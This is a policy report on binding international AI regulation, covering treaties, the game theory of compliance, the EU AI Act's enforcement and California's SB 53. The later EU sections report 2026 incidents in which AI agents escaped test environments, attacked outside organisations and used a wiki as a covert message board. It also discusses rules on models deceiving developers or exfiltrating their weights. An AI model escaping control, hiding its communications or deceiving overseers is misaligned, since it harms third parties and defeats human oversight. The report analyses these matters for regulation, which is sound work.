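# Binding international regulation of AI: whether it is feasible, and what AI companies would have to disclose

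## Binding rules, supranational bodies and kinds of disclosure

Binding international regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means legal rules on developing and using AI that apply in more than one country and carry consequences for those who break them. The debate centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and companies' work on their successors. Supporters argue that a powerful model can do damage far outside the country where a company built it, through cyberattacks, new weapons or a loss of human control over the system. Sceptics doubt that rival governments would accept such rules or keep to them.

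Binding regulation also depends on disclosure, because no authority can enforce a limit on a model that it does not know exists. Companies have recently been telling the public less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

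### From voluntary commitments to supranational rules

Rules on AI differ in how much freedom they leave companies or governments to walk away. Voluntary commitments leave the most, because a government or company that stops following them breaks no law. Most international texts on AI are voluntary. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, won the support of 193 countries for its recommendation on AI, but it asks them to apply the text voluntarily. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the G20's AI principles likewise create no direct legal obligation for states or organisations. The G7 countries wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still classes the code as soft law, which no court will enforce.

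A national law binds companies directly, and a regulator or court can punish a breach, but a domestic regulator has "limited reach beyond its borders" (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A country can extend that reach by making compliance a condition of selling to its residents, which works as long as the company wants to sell there.

Treaties bind states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, and a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Signing a treaty is often not enough to establish consent, because many treaties also require ratification, a separate act by which the state accepts the obligation. A party must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

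Companies are not parties to treaties. For a treaty to reach a company, a state with power over that company has to ratify the treaty, turn its terms into domestic law, and then enforce that law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*National Implementation Measures*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires each state party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing what the state itself may not do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. If a state signs a treaty but never ratifies it, its companies have no obligations under it. If the state ratifies but passes no law, it is in breach towards the other parties, but its companies may still have no rule to obey. Courts in some countries can apply certain treaty terms directly, because their own constitutions allow it.

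*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that human rights law is a poor tool for constraining private AI developers directly, but argues that it gives states a duty to regulate them to protect life. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding treaty that deals specifically with AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no obligation in it aimed at general-purpose models.

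The strongest form of international regulation is supranational, in which a body's decisions bind states or companies without each government's consent to each decision. The European Union is an existing example. Under Article 288 of its treaty (European Union, 2012), a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", and a decision can bind a named addressee, which may be a company. The member states consented once, in advance, when they ratified the treaties that created these powers.

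No global body has such powers over AI. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new organisations, describes Rumman Chowdhury's proposal for a global authority that could order changes to a company's generative AI models or halt their use. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest a milder system, in which an organisation would certify countries' regulation and those that failed would face trade barriers. The review also warns that US policy has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

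### Why the United States and China are decisive

A treaty works through states, so much depends on where AI companies are based. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with no other country above one. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba released the most. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

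If a hundred countries joined a treaty but these two did not, nearly every frontier developer would be free to continue its work at home. Other countries would still have some leverage through access to their markets and the supply of chips, almost all of which one Taiwanese company fabricates, but they could not send inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States hosts the largest companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to, so it gains little from binding itself internationally. China, in the institute's view, cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes. These are judgements about current politics, and the institute expects that a crisis could change them.

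### What a company discloses, to whom and when

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to someone. Its drafters must first decide what the information should cover. Released models are the easiest subject, since companies already publish "system cards" that describe what their models can do and how they tested them. A law could also require companies to disclose incidents in which a system caused serious harm or nearly did, their computing resources (how many chips they have, and where), or their research plans, which they guard most closely.

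Models used inside the company are a harder case for disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about models that do sensitive work, such as AI research or training newer models. The questions cover what share of the company's computing power these models use, whether they run without human steering for minutes or for days, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool the company's monitors. Outsiders could use the answers to judge how far a company has automated its research, which its public products show only later, if at all.

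Who should receive the information depends on how it could be misused. Publication lets journalists, researchers and customers check a company's claims, but it also informs competitors and attackers. Charnock and colleagues point out that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators, or to outside auditors under confidentiality agreements. This removes much of the commercial objection but, as they admit, not a company's fear that the regulator will dislike what it reads.

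Disclosure to another state must show inspectors enough for them to be sure of compliance, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists who study why arms control is rare, call this the transparency–security trade-off. It is hard to manage for general-purpose AI, because the same data centre may serve a hospital and an army.

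The remaining choice is when companies must report. If they give notice before training, the authority can still object, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A report before release can include test results, but by then the company may have used the model internally for months, and that is the period that worries many researchers. Reports after harm are based on real events but come too late for the victims. To cover the period before release, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report new benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

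### Training compute as a threshold

A law also has to specify which developers it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word fragments would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

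*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three practical merits of the measure: fairly authoritative methods exist for counting the operations, developers can estimate the total before building the model, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it from outside. The measure also spares small firms. When *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) was published, only a few companies could carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year.

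But a fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less training compute, so some dangerous models may fall below the threshold while harmless ones exceed it. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing thresholds and found none that imposes a duty based on this kind of computing.

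A compute threshold must meet stricter conditions if a rule is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two: training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Training spread over many small clusters would break the first condition, and algorithmic progress could break the second. Both the California report and *Beyond Training* recommend the threshold as an easy first filter, after which a regulator examines the model itself. That seems right for a disclosure duty, where wrongly including a model only creates some paperwork, but it is a weaker basis for a ban.

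### When a state complies

A government that restrains its own AI companies runs the risk that a rival will not do the same. Game theory can model this problem precisely as two states each choosing between restraint and advancing. The table gives one state's payoff in each outcome under two published models. The units are arbitrary, so payoffs can be compared only within a column.

| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
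|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It advances, the other holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back, the other advances | 0 | 0.6 |

The trust dilemma comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The paper argues that even the winner would do badly, because the race could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or wreck the winner's own political order. A state therefore does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do so (a payoff of 10 rather than 2) and to advance if it expects its rival to advance (1 rather than 0), so each complies only if it believes that the other does.

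If p is the probability that the rival is holding back, restraint is the better choice when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p is above one in nine. With these numbers, very rough monitoring would be enough, as Katzke and Futerman argue. But the result depends on the payoff of 10. If it were 4, p would have to be above one in three.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a stronger temptation. A state that advances alone gets a payoff of 3.2, more than the 2.5 it gets from joint restraint. With no monitoring, advancing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both advance and get 1.0 each. Trust cannot help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would be even quicker to cheat.

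Detection helps if it comes in time for the rival to respond. If the rival finds out and restarts its own programme, the cheater's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0. With a chance q of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. This falls to 2.5 when q is about 32%, which removes the incentive to cheat. The threat to restart is credible, because a state that knows its rival is advancing gets 1.0 by joining the race and 0.6 by waiting. However, at a 32% chance of timely detection, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

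The gain from an agreement must also exceed the burden of monitoring it. In Gan's example, joint restraint leaves each state 1.5 better off than a race would, but the necessary monitoring uses up about 0.86 of that at the start of a pause. The burden then grows because stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a secret programme would need less and less time to catch up and inspectors would have to find it faster. After about 19 months, the agreement is no longer worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that with nearly instant verification, a cheater would have to turn its secret lead into a decisive advantage within perhaps hours.

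The two models differ on whether winning alone is better for a government than joint restraint. The answer depends on what leaders believe about war and loss of control. Mutual racing is a stable outcome in both models, so observing a race does not show whether the governments want to win or would each prefer a pause.

### When a company complies

For a company the calculation is simpler. Let g be its gain from a breach, p the chance that the authority catches it, and F the total penalty, including any lost sales or damage to its name. A company that looks only at expected money complies if

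g < p × F.

The same inequality applies to the states in Gan's model. They gain 0.7 by cheating (3.2 − 2.5) and lose 2.2 if caught (3.2 − 1.0). Dividing 0.7 by 2.2 gives the 32% above.

For a hypothetical company with a turnover of $40 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $300 million. If leaving an alarming test result out of a report let the company release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $100 million, it would still comply. The omission would be profitable only if the chance of detection fell below one in twelve.

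If the fine were a fixed $1 million per violation instead of a percentage, a violation would cost the company $1 million if it were certain to be caught, and an expected $250,000 if the chance of being caught were one in four. The authority would have to find and prove 100 violations to cancel out a gain of $100 million. The EU's AI Act ties its fines to turnover, while California's frontier AI law caps them at a fixed sum per violation.

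It is easier to write a penalty into law than to raise the chance of being caught, especially for disclosure duties, because the evidence of a breach is the information the company has withheld. Chatham House observes that regulators mostly rely on what developers report themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Whistleblowers, auditors and inspectors can raise the chance of detection. If, without them, the invented company faced only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught, the expected cost of its $1.2 billion fine would be $12 million.

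## The EU AI Act: a supranational regulator with powers over AI companies

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand documents from an AI company in San Francisco, test its model, require it to withdraw the model from Europe, and fine it. No member state has to approve these steps. The powers come from the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which also covers uses of AI such as police face recognition and sorting job applications. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models is the closest law in force to the supranational regulation that some people want for frontier AI worldwide.

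The chapter applies to "providers", meaning those who develop a general-purpose model, or commission one, and place it on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. According to guidance from the European Commission, it applies to providers wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers.

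### What every provider must document or publish

Article 53, in the Commission's version updated to July 2026, requires a provider to keep technical documentation on its model and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the origin of the training data, the amount of computing, the training time and an estimate of the energy consumption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish some of these facts about their largest systems, but they must give them to the Commission on request.

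Firms that build products on the model have a right to a smaller set of information. The provider must tell them enough about the model's capabilities and limitations to use it sensibly and meet their own duties under the Act, but may protect its trade secrets.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect notices that authors and publishers use to opt their works out of data mining.

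Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The template requires a list of the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by volume (less for small firms). Of the four duties in Article 53, only this one produces a document for the general public. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many companies have published summaries that lack detail, or no summary at all.

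Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

### What changes at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring disclosure before a model exists.

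Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and that the Commission must keep a public list of the models that do pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its tested abilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. The California report recommended this combination of a compute filter and a closer review.

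Providers of these models have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

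The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count, so if a model breaks out of a test environment and someone stops it before it does damage, the definition does not clearly require a report.

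### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives companies wide discretion over what counts as an adequate evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, narrows that discretion for companies that sign it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

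Signatories must write a safety framework that defines levels of risk by what a model can do, lists the safeguards each level requires, estimates when the company's models will reach the next level, and names the people responsible. Signatories must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also set points during development at which they will run lighter tests, so that assessment does not begin only just before release.

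For each model, the company then writes a model report. In it, the company describes the model and the evaluations, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. The report also covers how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and so includes some information about its research. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or cannot find qualified evaluators.

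The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days if critical infrastructure is down, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
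|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, national authorities | On request |
| Capabilities and limitations | Firms that build on the model | While the model is available |
| Summary of training content | The public | At release |
| Notice of passing 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission | Within two weeks |
| Safety framework (Code only) | AI Office | Within five business days of adoption |
| Model report (Code only) | AI Office | At release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
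| Serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days |

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed, if this is necessary to reduce risk. Only the AI Office receives the full versions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the most intrusive reporting duties. It called the copyright chapter overreach and said that other parts would damage innovation. Meta signed nothing. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

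A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 53, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European technical standard has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. The Commission has told such companies to expect more questions. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

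Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. It also reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail.

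The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation described above and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

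If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Draft procedural rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

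Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to fulfil its duties, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Such an agreement would probably suit both sides in many cases, since a withdrawal would also hurt every European business that uses the model.

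Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, tell it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

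The same maximum fine applies to breaking the substantive rules, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure. This is sensible because the company holds the evidence. If lying to the regulator carried a much smaller fine than the breach it concealed, a guilty company would do best to lie.

### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give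 outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said some providers got no request on safety because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

By then two incidents had made the subject urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

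A further case in September tested the reporting duty. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

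That same week, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though not as an evaluation under Article 92. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission had the power to require it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report of further questions from the Commission. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed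 in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

According to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies in early December and could open them that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

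In four months the Commission has publicly used only one of its formal powers, the mildest. It has announced no compulsory evaluation, corrective measure or fine under the model rules. It is too early to take this as evidence of weakness, because EU competition and data protection cases often take years. But frontier companies release new models every few months, so a decision in 2028 about a model from 2026 would mostly serve as a warning to others.

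Staff numbers may explain some of the pace. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 employees, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the AI safety team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

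The Office also has sources other than the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for firms that build on a model and suspect its provider of a breach.

### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before enforcement began. It postponed the centrepiece of the law, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Omnibus also gave providers of synthetic content generators already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable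 marks to the generators' output.

The Omnibus did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers or the date on which the Commission could begin to enforce them. The largest American developers therefore got no extra time to comply, while a small European company that sells recruitment software got more than a year. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

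### Research, testing and internal use

The summer incidents happened during testing, which is the activity the Act is least certain to cover. Article 2 excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the incidents outside the Act.

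If the company was already selling the model when it ran the tests, they did not take place before market release, and the second exclusion does not apply. For an unreleased model, the Commission has a harder case. It could point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so a company that later sells the model must have managed those risks properly. Bloomberg's sources, as Stanciuc relays them, describe a similar theory, in which the escapes count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But almost all frontier research eventually leads to a product, so if a later sale brought a model's whole history under the Act, the exclusion would cover very little.

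Article 2 keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, but it is unclear whether this covers an agent that breaks into another company's servers. Although these break-ins happened in the real world, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended them. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

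The Act also seems not to cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. A Californian company, for example, might finish a model, never sell it, and use it for months to write code and design its successors. Although the Act's preamble says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, those obligations fall on providers that place a model on the market, and the Act counts a company's own use of an AI system as "putting into service" only if the use takes place in the EU. The Commission would learn about the Californian model only if the company mentioned it in the paperwork for a model that it does sell.

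### Secrecy and self-reporting

The Commission must keep everything it receives confidential. Article 53 places all documentation, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules, which also protect source code. Companies would fight the disclosure duties much harder without this protection. But confidentiality also means that outside researchers cannot check a model report for mistakes, and that the rest of the world learns little from documents about models it uses too.

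The AI Office therefore has to do the checking itself, and so far it has mostly relied on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Article 92 would already allow much of this, since it gives the Commission access to the model. But someone still has to rerun the tests, which for a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and a fair amount of time.

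### Leaving Europe, and pressure from Washington

A company that finds the rules too burdensome can keep its model out of Europe. Companies have withheld or delayed AI products there before, though over other laws. In 2024 Meta withheld new Llama models that could process images, mainly because of a dispute over data protection, and Apple delayed its iPhone AI features in the EU until 2025 because of competition rules. It is hard to tell how common the practice is in 2026. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

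Whether a company's threat to leave is credible depends on how much it sells in Europe. Suppose the EU provides 20% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover then equals 15% of a year's European sales, which is a substantial loss but hardly a reason to leave. If the EU provides only 3% of turnover, the maximum fine equals a whole year's European sales, and leaving looks much more reasonable. The Act therefore has the most power over companies that already have many European customers. A Chinese developer that sells mostly at home, for example, would have less to lose by leaving.

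A company's withdrawal from the EU market would also do little for Europe's safety, because an escaped agent can attack a server in Austria even if the model behind it is not sold there. The company would no longer have duties under the Act, and the Commission would lose its access to information.

The American government is a different kind of obstacle. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A year earlier, he had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. The Commission is exposed to these threats because it also runs the EU's trade policy, so it both decides whether to fine OpenAI and negotiates with Washington over tariffs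 on cars.

There is no clear evidence that such threats have changed a decision under the AI Act, and the preparations against OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the threats have not stopped the Commission from trying to enforce it. The first proposed fine will be a better test of whether they influence the Commission.

### Why the model works in Europe

Two things made the Act possible, and neither has much to do with AI. First, the member states had already given the EU the necessary powers. The legal basis of both the original Act and the Omnibus is Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. Such laws need a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 55% of the states, with 65% of the population), and they bind even the governments that vote against them. The EU also already had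 an executive with decades of practice in fining foreign companies and a court whose judgments member states generally obey, so lawmakers only had to add AI to what these institutions regulate.

The second is the EU's market of about 450 million relatively rich people, which gives the Commission influence over foreign companies that want to sell to them.

The first condition barely exists worldwide. The closest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members, including those that voted no or had no vote. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it cannot impose rules on the two countries that matter most. Both would have to transfer new powers to any other world regulator. In Europe, six countries began this process in 1951 by transferring powers over coal and steel. It took more than seventy years of further treaties and court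 cases to produce a body that can ask for an AI company's source code, whereas advocates of a world regulator usually want one within a few years.

The market condition would also be hard to meet at world scale. The EU can put pressure on outside companies because it can shut them out of its market. A world authority would have no outsiders and no market of its own, so it would have to ask its members to close theirs. A group of large economies could do this without the United States or China by agreeing on common conditions of sale. This is a more realistic way to extend the European model than a world regulator. Companies would also lose more by leaving, because they would have to give up Japan, Britain or India as well as the EU.

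But such a group would face the same limit as the EU, because conditions of sale apply to products. These conditions can require a company to explain and test what it sells, and perhaps to disclose something about how it was made. They give regulators very little power over a model that the company never offers for sale, and none over a government that builds its own.

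## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are less than an hour's drive away. California can therefore regulate how these companies build and use a model even before they sell it, which the EU can hardly do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

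### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion word fragments of training data to reach it. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, also counts computing used for later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

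Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a very large model with investors' money would have few duties until its revenue passed that threshold.

Nearly everything in the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

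A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for handling such risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the legislature set no level of acceptable risk. Each company writes its own rules and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

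A company that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers have to include little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

California's law has a separate requirement for models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This requirement goes further than the EU's law, but the developer decides what to assess, and the state receives only a summary.

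All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
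- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, so the public will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not necessarily which companies had them.

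SB 53 also forbids developers to silence or punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing the protection to these employees. An engineer on a product team who saw an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a contractor might have no protection. This weakens enforcement considerably, because the state has few other ways to find out that a company has left something out.

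Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach. The penalty clause applies only to large developers and covers missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the company's own framework. The fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law gives the state no power to test a model or enter a data centre.

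### More and less in New York and Illinois

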